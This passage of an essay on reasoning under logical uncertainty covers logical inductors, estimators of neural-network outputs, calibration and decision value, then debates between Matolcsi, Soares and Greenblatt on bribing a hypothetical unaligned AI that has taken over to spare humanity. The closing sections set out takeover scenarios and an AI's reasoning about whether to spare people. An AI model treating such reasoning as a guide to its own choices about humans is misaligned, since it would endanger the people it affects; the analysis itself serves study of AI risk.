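The amount a trader buys of one sentence may depend on the prices of others, so the algorithm can't set the prices one at a time. The proof uses an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader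 buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying lists of fractions until the combined trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

The continuity requirement matters because a sentence can refer to its own price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below $0.50. Traders would profit by buying it at $0.40, where it is true, and by selling it at $0.50, where it is false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Continuity makes a trader switch gradually, so there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

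The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars over all days, which never exceeds $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would make unlimited gains, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of them, such as 1/32. The other copies' budgets limit their weighted losses to $2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

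### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of credences from this one criterion. One is that the price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving between, say, $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one.

In the limit, the prices are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, with every theorem priced at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. A logical inductor thus approaches the logical omniscience that orthodox Bayesians require from the start. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

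A reasoner could achieve coherence in the limit just by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor must assign good probabilities before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs, and each run takes far longer than the last. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but the theorem prover may take millions of days to confirm it. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1. If the price fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could profit without limit by buying a share, waiting for the confirmation and repeating. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

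The prices match the frequency of true sentences when no efficient trader can find a pattern. For example, the sentences might claim that the digit of pi is a 7 at each of a series of extremely remote places. If one in ten of these claims is true and no efficient strategy can pick out a group with a different share of true claims, the prices approach 0.10. This theorem supports the sensible person's 50% for an even digit in the 10³⁰th place, though applying it to pi still relies on the unproved assumption that the digits have no pattern an efficient trader could use.

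Another theorem is that the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence comes to match its own estimate of the probability it will assign later. Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.40 that alignment is hard plans an experiment. She would raise her credence to 0.70 after a bad result and lower it to 0.20 after a good one. If she thinks a bad result has a probability of 0.4, her expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40, which matches her present credence. If she thinks the probability is 0.8, the average is 0.60, and that should be her credence now.

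### No promise about one sentence on one day

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if we replace its prices for the first trillion days with arbitrary ones, since traders can make only limited gains in that time. It could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for all of those days. Someone who prices "alignment is hard" at 0.40 today can't defend that number, or criticize someone else's 0.90, by citing the criterion alone.

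We also can't compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, so for a small enough margin we would eventually see the price outside the margin after the named day. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by checking smaller and smaller margins while also searching for a proof, but no algorithm can decide this for arithmetic.

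The same weakness affects extrapolation from small AI systems to large ones. Let the nth sentence state that a training method meets the standard for systems of size n. If all these sentences are provable, the reasoner's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if checking a large system takes far longer than n days. This convergence doesn't by itself justify trusting a method that has worked so far, because the theorem allows any finite number of bad credences first, and these could cover all of the few sizes that laboratories will build.

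Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. It searches by brute force for both strategies and prices, and they call its running time "abysmal". It also can't concentrate on a question that matters for a decision, an ability Savage wanted from a theory that allows for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that its method of updating beliefs is not very transparent, so a researcher can't easily learn from it how to revise her own.

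Garrabrant and colleagues report that if a computable method's credences become coherent in the limit, they cannot also approach 1, as we might want, for every true claim of the form "for every x, …" as the method checks more cases, however fast it is. "This system never misbehaves, however long it runs" is a claim of this form. If it is true but unprovable, a logical inductor's credence in it will settle below 1, no matter how many checks succeed.

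Some caution about such claims still makes sense. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture holds for every n below 906,150,257 but fails at that number.

### Estimating a network's average output

A credence is an estimate of a truth value, with truth counting as 1 and falsehood as 0. We can also estimate other fixed mathematical quantities that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. ARC studies heuristic estimators, which are algorithms that combine incomplete arguments about a quantity into a best guess and revise it when given another argument. They treat quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. For example, if X averages 2 and Y averages 3, the default estimate for the average of XY is 6. If a calculation then shows that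 X and Y tend to be high together, with a covariance of 0.5, the estimate rises to 6.5.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind to neural networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer feeds into the next. The task is to find a network's average output over random inputs, given its weights. The answer is mathematically determined, but calculating it exactly is usually infeasible. The common approach is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

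We can calculate the average output of a very small network from its weights, without running it. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron then replaces negative sums with 0, which makes its average output 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

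In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer's values by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The algorithm passes these cumulants from layer to layer and ignores most of those above a chosen order. Including higher orders takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this technique, cumulant propagation, in 2022.

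Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a typical error of ε. Each run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations when ε is at most about 1/n. For a network with 256 neurons per layer, that suggests about 256 times fewer operations, though the formulas ignore constant factors. In experiments with four hidden layers of this width, the algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

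The advantage of these estimates over sampling grows as events become rarer. In the small example, the chance that the neuron's sum exceeds 30, which is six standard deviations above the mean, is about one in a billion. The formula for the bell curve gives this directly, whereas sampling would take about a billion runs to produce one case. Wu and colleagues suggest that training with such estimates could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophic failures.

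The theorems cover networks of a fixed depth whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and they bound the average error over random choices of weights. The estimate for a particular network can be much worse than the average. Training makes the weights far from random and may create the connections that an estimator ignores by default. The method also needs a formal description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulated environments but not for everything people might type into a chatbot.

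Even so, unlike logical induction, this approach gives a bounded reasoner a number for a given network in a reasonable time. Researchers can check the method's accuracy by comparing that number with the result of extensive sampling, at least on the kinds of network where sampling is feasible.

### What a share in "alignment is hard" would pay for

Traders can't trade a share in "alignment is hard" until they agree on when it pays out. Suppose they have agreed on the standard of alignment, the data and the type of system, and measure difficulty by how much alignment adds to the cost of building the system. A researcher has a credence of 0.30 that it adds at most 10%, 0.60 that it adds at most 100%, and 0.80 that it adds at most 900%. Her credence that alignment is hard is then 0.70, 0.40 or 0.20, depending on whether "hard" means adding more than 10%, 100% or 900%. Two people who report credences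 of 0.40 and 0.70 may therefore have the same cost estimates and differ only in what they mean by "hard".

Precise claims also make inconsistencies visible. If she priced "at most 10%" at $0.35 and "at most 100%" at $0.30, a trader could sell her a share of the first, buy a share of the second from her and keep the $0.05 difference. Whenever the first share pays, the second does too, so the trader can't lose.

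A claim can be precise and still be hard to settle. Take the claim that some program of at most a million characters, running for at most 10²⁶ steps, produces a system that passes a given test. Finding such a program would settle it. If none exists, only a proof could realistically show that, because the number of programs to try has about two million digits.

This distorts prices in a real market. Suppose the researcher has a credence of 0.60 that such a program exists. If it exists, she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will find it by 2036. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will prove so by then. So the question has a 0.30 probability of being settled "yes" by 2036 and a 0.04 probability of being settled "no". If traders get their money back when the question is still open in 2036, a fair price for a share in "yes" is 0.30/0.34, or about $0.88. An observer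 who took this price for her credence would conclude that she gives the hard world a probability of 12% instead of 40%.

Her 40% can also get its meaning from what would change it. If no proof or experiment would, the number isn't an estimate of anything. A proof that an easy method works should bring it close to 0, allowing for mistakes in the proof. Experiments can move it too, just as the Miller–Rabin test can move a credence that a number is prime. Running a program on a few inputs takes little computation, but it gives evidence about the program's behaviour on all inputs, which would take far more to compute. So a result on how training generalizes can reasonably change someone's mind about mathematics, which the orthodox view couldn't explain.

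### Calibration on mathematical claims

Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the claims to which they give 40% credence are true. Calibration is easy to check for some mathematical claims. The digit 7 appears 99,800 times in the first million decimal places of pi, so someone who gave 10% credence to a 7 at each place would be almost perfectly calibrated.

Famous open problems don't offer this kind of record. In William Gasarch's three polls of computer scientists, the share who expected that P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The polls didn't measure how confident respondents were, so the 88% could all have been 60% sure or all 99.9% sure. Nobody can score their answers yet, since the question is still open.

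Scoring credences also requires many claims. A well-calibrated person who gives 40% to each of 100 independent claims should expect between 30 and 50 of them to be true. With only ten claims, anything from one to seven would be unsurprising, so it would be hard to tell a true rate of 40% from one of 60%. The problems that mathematicians have solved may also be unrepresentative of those still open, for the same reason that the $0.88 price was misleading.

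Garrabrant and colleagues show that even a long record can mislead when claims depend on each other. In their example, the first claim stands alone, the next 10 are all true or all false together, and so are the next 100, the next 1,000 and so on. A remote digit of pi decides each group. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every claim 50%. But at the end of each group, that group makes up at least 90% of the claims so far, so at least 90% of all the claims are true or at least 90% are false. A logical inductor's calibration can look equally bad at times. The claims it gives 80% are guaranteed to be true 80% of the time in the long run only if the frequency of true claims among them converges.

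Claims about alignment probably depend on each other in this way. If a researcher gives 40% to each of 100 claims that methods will fail, and all of them depend on whether training generalizes well, nearly all could be true or nearly all false. She can build a more informative record by forecasting narrower results that other researchers will publish within months, such as whether a given method still works on a model ten times larger. A good record on those forecasts would be a reason to take her 40% seriously. But the forecasts would only cover systems that people can still check, and her 40% depends largely on whether the results also hold for more capable systems.

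## Acting when some of the worlds considered may be impossible

Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.40 that alignment is hard runs a laboratory and must decide whether to build a very capable system now or wait. Building is worth +10 if alignment is easy, because people get the benefits, and −100 if it is hard, because they lose control of the system. Waiting is worth 0 either way. Given her credences, building has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so she waits. She would build only if her credence in the hard world were below 1/11, or about 9%.

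### What a proof would be worth

Now suppose a mathematician can tell her, before she decides, whether alignment is hard. She gives a probability of 0.6 to hearing that it is easy, in which case she will build and gain 10. Otherwise she will wait and get 0. Her expected value is 6 with the answer and 0 without it, so the answer is worth 6 to her.

As with the ticket on a digit of pi, the orthodox theory assigns no value to learning the answer, because a logically omniscient agent would already know it. Imitating such an agent is also dangerous. If the researcher rounded her credence of 0.40 down to 0, she would build, even though the expected value of building is 34 lower than that of waiting by her original credences.

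On Stalnaker's account, building is as safe in many of the worlds that make up her 40% as it is in any other world, so the loss of 100 should not be assigned to those worlds. Models that include impossible worlds can assign that loss to a world where systems misbehave, even if mathematics rules that world out.

The figure of −34 can also be read as the average result of always building over many decisions, though an orthodox Bayesian may object that it averages a real outcome with an impossible one. Suppose the researcher faces 100 such decisions, each depending on a different mathematical question, and the answer is unfavourable in 40 of them, as her credences suggest. If she always builds, her total is 60 × 10 − 40 × 100 = −3,400. If she always waits, it is 0. If she first finds out each answer, losing 5 each time, and builds only when it is favourable, it is 600 − 500 = 100. All three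 totals are for the actual world. This argument is weaker for alignment itself, because she faces that decision once and has little evidence that her credences about it are well calibrated.

Experiments are worth less than proofs, and some are worth nothing. Suppose an experiment gives a warning 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. If she sees no warning, her credence in the hard world falls to 0.04/0.52, or about 8%, which is just low enough for her to build. The experiment is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8. If it gave a warning only 85% of the time when alignment is hard, her credence after no warning would be 11%. She would wait whatever the result, so the experiment would be worthless for this decision.

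### How much reasoning to do

Pettigrew uses the same kind of calculation to work out when people should reason further. He starts from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision, judged by the person's own credences. Pettigrew applies it to the worlds a person hasn't yet ruled out, including impossible ones. Learning a logical truth rules out some of these worlds, just as an observation does. Since reasoning takes effort, a person should reason further when the expected improvement in their decisions outweighs that effort.

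Pettigrew's account answers a common worry about relaxing the requirement of omniscience, that people could then never be criticized for failing to think. On this account, a logic teacher who doubts a simple law is irrational because checking it would take the teacher almost no effort, but a first-year student who has just learned the method may not be, because the same check would take the student more effort. The account doesn't require anyone to sort contradictions into blatant and subtle ones.

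Pettigrew also offers a new explanation of why an ideal reasoner would know all of logic but not how every coin lands. If reasoning takes an agent no effort, the theorem implies that the agent should work out everything that might matter. Observation still takes effort, so the agent may reasonably not know how some coins land. Smithies reached a similar conclusion by arguing that logical facts justify believing them, whereas Pettigrew's explanation relies only on whether finding out is worth the effort.

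The theorem assumes that people learn by deleting worlds and scaling up the weights of the rest. Updating this way was the wrong response when Kelly noticed the inference she had missed about the bear, because it lowered her credence that a cub was nearby. Pettigrew avoids her case by requiring every sentence to be either true or false at each world, which rules out worlds like hers, where some sentences are neither.

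Pettigrew's rule also gives little guidance to someone who hasn't considered how two questions are related. Suppose the researcher has a credence of 0.4 that alignment is hard and the same credence that debate fails as a training method. Finding out whether debate fails is worth 6 to her if the two claims are true in exactly the same worlds, but nothing if they are independent, because then she will wait whatever she learns. Her credences fit either case. Pettigrew holds that she must investigate only if the benefit exceeds what she gives up on every assignment of weights that fits her credences. She therefore has no obligation to investigate here, however little she would give up.

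### Who can use evidence that alignment is hard

The proof is useful for the researcher's own decision only because it might show that alignment is easy. She already plans to wait, so a proof that alignment is hard would not change what she does. That proof would matter more to people who would otherwise build.

Suppose a rival laboratory has a credence of only 0.05 that alignment is hard. It calculates the expected value of building as 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it builds, and everyone shares the consequences. The expected value of those consequences is −34 under the researcher's credences. If only she learns whether alignment is hard, the rival still builds and nothing improves. But if alignment is hard and she can demonstrate it to the rival, the rival stops. Being able to give a convincing demonstration therefore raises the expected value from −34 to 6, a gain of 40.

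Some people in the field argue on similar grounds that measuring the difficulty of alignment may be more urgent than reducing it. If alignment is hard and time is short, researchers may not be able to solve it, but they could still show that it is hard. Laboratories and governments might then coordinate to stop, which is difficult while many of them believe existing methods will work.

Evidence of this kind usually concerns particular methods. Showing that one method fails doesn't show that alignment is hard, since another might succeed easily, but it can still be a good reason for a laboratory that relies on that method to stop. A harder problem is that a method may fail only with systems more capable than their overseers. Experiments on weaker systems could then miss the failure, and as the 85% example shows, even a moderate chance of missing it can make an experiment useless as a reason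 to build.

Researchers who look only for persuasive evidence of hardness may also become too pessimistic themselves.

### Risks that civilizations share

The researcher's expected value is the same whether the danger comes from mathematics or from chance, but the source can matter a lot when many groups face the same danger.

Imagine 1,000 civilizations on distant planets, each about to build advanced AI. In one case, each survives if its own fair coin lands heads. In another, survival depends on a single mathematical fact. If the fact is favourable, every civilization survives, and if it is unfavourable, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. Someone who doesn't know which is true gives each possibility a credence of 0.5.

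| What survival depends on | Each civilization's chance | Expected number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each | 0.5 | 500 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| One mathematical fact for all | 0.50005 | 500.05 | About 0.45 |
| A separate remote digit of pi for each | 0.5 | 500 | About 10⁻³⁰¹ |

The 0.45 comes from multiplying 0.5, the credence that the fact is unfavourable, by 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 0.905), the chance that all 1,000 civilizations would then fail. A single civilization has practically the same odds in every row, so its odds alone would not show the difference.

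The last row shows that mathematical risks don't have to be shared. If each civilization depends on a different digit, and nobody knows of a pattern connecting the digits, then the credence that all of them are unfavourable is as low as it is for coins. A shared mathematical risk is unusual because the same theorems hold everywhere, so spreading out doesn't protect civilizations from it as it would from a single asteroid.

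A comment on *Quantum versus logical bombs*, an online discussion of this difference, describes a hypothetical choice between losing nine of humanity's ten planets for certain and taking a 9/10 chance, decided by a logical fact, of losing all ten. On average one planet survives either way, so someone who values planets in proportion to their number will be indifferent, but someone who cares more about the first surviving planet than the tenth will prefer the certain loss. If the value of n planets is √n, for example, the certain loss leaves a value of 1, while the gamble has an average value of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32.

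Civilizations could reduce a shared risk by choosing different strategies. Suppose 1,000 civilizations must each choose between two alignment methods, exactly one of which works, and all have a credence of 0.6 that it is the first. If they all choose the first method, each has a 60% chance of surviving, but there is a 40% chance that none does. If each tosses a coin to choose, its own chance falls to 50%, but at least one civilization is almost certain to survive. Accepting the lower chance makes sense only for civilizations that care about others surviving or expect the survivors to help them.

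A comment on *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* argues that randomizing may not be enough. Suppose an examiner asks students to guess which fruit they have in mind, and you know that an equally clever student has already failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should avoid "apple" instead of picking a fruit at random. Similarly, if civilizations like ours have already failed, we should avoid the strategy they most likely chose. This advice depends on knowing that such civilizations existed and failed, but nobody has observed one.

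### A 20% chance and 20% of the branches

This difference between shared and independent risks mattered in a dispute about whether successful civilizations could rescue failed ones. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that humanity should simulate many civilizations about to build AI, if it aligns a superintelligence and comes to control much of the universe. An unaligned AI that takes over one of these simulations would receive ten real planets if it leaves the simulated humans alive and free.

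An AI that takes over the real Earth would not know whether it was in a simulation. If it spares humanity, it gives up about one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if it assigns a probability above 1/11 to being in a simulation. As Matolcsi acknowledges, this amounts to a trade in which people in successful worlds give up planets so that people in unsuccessful ones survive.

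Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, doubts that there are enough successful worlds to provide the compensation. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares points out that a 20% chance of success does not mean success in 20% of the branches starting from now. He guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that nearly all branches turn out the same way, although we don't know which way.

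For example, someone might have a credence of 0.2 in facts under which every branch succeeds, and 0.8 in facts under which success takes 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Their overall credence in success is 0.2, but the share of branches that succeed is either 100% or 2⁻⁷⁵, about 1 in 4 × 10²². In the second case, the survivors could hardly buy one star for people in the other branches, even if they spent everything they had. Soares later explained that he chose 75 to mark roughly this threshold, not as an estimate.

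Some of the facts that determine the outcome may be mathematical, such as whether a practical training method generalizes well, and those are the same in every branch. But Soares also mentions facts about how people respond to arguments and how governments respond to public opinion, which could differ in branches that split off long enough ago.

Matolcsi asks why we should count only the branches starting from now, when civilizations that separated from ours 200 years ago might also be willing to pay. Those civilizations only need to be similar enough to ours that our proposal is evidence of what they would do. They could also make up for a low success rate by running more simulations or offering larger payments.

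In a later exchange, he argued that Soares's figure would undermine Soares's own work. Which people were born in the past 50 years depended on quantum events. If such events could change the chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵ over that period, then one person's career could change it by no more than that, and the person would do more good by paying for malaria nets. Soares replied that an outcome can be determined in advance and still depend on what people choose, and that his work matters in the worlds where the outcome is sensitive to it. He also agreed that 75 quantum events spread over 50 years could produce a very different population. The malaria argument therefore refutes a claim about the past 50 years that Soares doesn't make, but not his claim about the last few years or months.

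According to Soares, more branches succeed if we go back further, but the people in them are less like us, have more failed civilizations to consider, and would find it hard to tell which of these really existed. Suppose that one in a billion related branches succeeds, or about 2⁻³⁰, and that its inhabitants spread the resources they give away over 2⁵⁰ times as many imagined civilizations as really existed. Our share is then about 2⁻⁸⁰ of a universe, again less than a star. The 2⁵⁰ is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

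### Insurance before anyone knows the odds

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, defended a broader scheme in which civilizations throughout the universe would insure each other against losing control of AI. Those that kept control would spend a small fraction of their resources persuading the AIs that had taken over elsewhere to spare their creators. This scheme doesn't rely on branches of human history.

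Soares objected that a competent civilization could work out that it was likely to succeed, and would then have no reason to join a pool full of likely failures. He compared this to sharing cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that people could join the pool at ten, before they took up smoking. Suppose each planet thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control, and further thought could show that the chance is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Before doing that thinking, every planet would prefer to make the agreement.

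He compared this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, with a digit of pi in place of the usual coin. If the digit is odd, a very good predictor asks you for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been odd. Before computing the digit, you expect a policy of paying to be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing to be worth nothing. If you then compute the digit and find that it is odd, paying costs you $100, and there is no possible world in which you get the $10,000.

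*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version of this problem, which it credits to Wei Dai. You write your decision procedure now, while you are unsure whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd, but the procedure will be able to compute the digit before it acts. If you think each answer is 50% likely, you would probably want the procedure to pay even when it has proved that the digit is unfavorable to you.

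Free information can therefore be harmful here, despite Good's theorem. If looking up the digit would make you refuse to pay, the chance to look costs you $4,950 in expectation. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that the theorem requires that your actions don't influence which state the world is in, and that its guarantee can fail in strategic situations where they do. In this bet, whether the predictor pays depends on what you would do. The earlier choice between building and waiting involved no such predictor, so this problem doesn't affect the proof's value of 6.

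In Soares's view, the predictor is offering to reward a decision that doesn't depend on the digit, and you should accept if the reward is greater than the value of using that information. He thinks this, rather than a promise, makes it rational to pay. Accepting may be reasonable for a remote digit, provided the predictor didn't look it up first and make the offer only because it was odd. But a civilization's competence affects all its reasoning, so to decide without relying on that competence, it would have to evaluate the insurance no better than an incompetent civilization could. Soares compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print or think about it too hard.

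Another participant replied that the party to the agreement would be the aligned superintelligence that a successful civilization builds, and that it could reason without considering how competent its creators had been. It does seem able to do this, but it still needs a motive to set aside what it knows about them.

Their other disagreement is about how correlated civilizations' failures are. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of the civilizations that now seem about as competent as ours would keep control. In Soares's example, which uses similar numbers, one civilization in a thousand survives, each survivor spends a millionth of its resources, and various losses leave only a thousandth of what is spent. Each civilization in the pool would then have about a trillionth of a universe spent on it, or 40 billion stars if a universe has 4 × 10²² stars. But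 Soares considers it quite possible that failures are far more correlated than this, because alignment may be too hard for every civilization at roughly our level.

The disagreement depends on whether any civilization in the pool would survive to pay if the shared fact is unfavourable. In the example of 1,000 civilizations, with a survival rate of 1 in 10,000 under that fact, there is a 90% chance that none does. With a million civilizations and the same rate, about 100 survive on average, and the chance that none does is below 10⁻⁴³. A larger pool can therefore deal with strong correlation as long as some civilizations succeed under the unfavourable fact. If no feasible method works, a larger pool helps only through civilizations that never build such a system.

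### Promises to a world that turns out to be impossible

Suppose humanity makes an agreement of this kind when it has a credence of 0.4 that alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, humanity succeeds and hands over ten planets. If it is hard, an AI takes over but spares everyone, which people value as much as 1,000 planets. The agreement is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 10 = 394 planets in expectation. Humanity then succeeds, and mathematicians prove that alignment is easy. Humanity now knows that every world in which the agreement would have saved people is impossible. Should it still hand over the ten planets?

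Matolcsi expects the motive to fade even without such a proof. He and his friends would have survived by then, and ten planets might seem a lot to give up to rescue strangers in other worlds. He wants to commit himself now so that his future self will give them up anyway. In the comments, a critic compares this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in a hundred million of that fortune on toys. The critic doubts that future people will feel they owe their former selves anything, and thinks that even a tiny fraction may matter much more to them than it does to people now.

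Breaking the promise may leave real people unprotected if the other party lives in a different branch. But if the other party's world is mathematically impossible, keeping the promise benefits nobody there, so anyone who cares only about the actual world has no reason to keep it. The AI in the hard case can reason the same way. It can prove that alignment was hard, and so that the humans who were supposed to reward it could never have existed. If it expects those humans to break their promise once they have a proof, it has no reason to spare anyone. The agreement can protect people only if both sides still take account of a world they have proved impossible.

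Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts. An updateless agent would hand over the ten planets, but Soares acknowledges that there is still no good account of how to be updateless about logic. An agent can't ignore all the mathematics it has learned, because it needs some to evaluate the agreement. A logical inductor's probabilities change from day to day, and nothing in its definition determines which day's probabilities should decide whether to keep a promise. An agent that uses its probabilities from after the proof will refuse to hand over the planets, but one that uses probabilities from before it understood alignment at all may be bound by agreements with almost any world it once failed to rule out.

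The agent also needs to know what the AI in the impossible world would have done. Classical logic doesn't help, because a contradiction implies both "the AI spares everyone" and "the AI spares no one". The agent could instead imagine a world that differs from ours only in how hard alignment is. But mathematical facts are connected, so changing how well a training method generalizes might also change the arithmetic the AI uses to decide whether to keep its side of the agreement, and no accepted theory specifies how much of that arithmetic to hold fixed.
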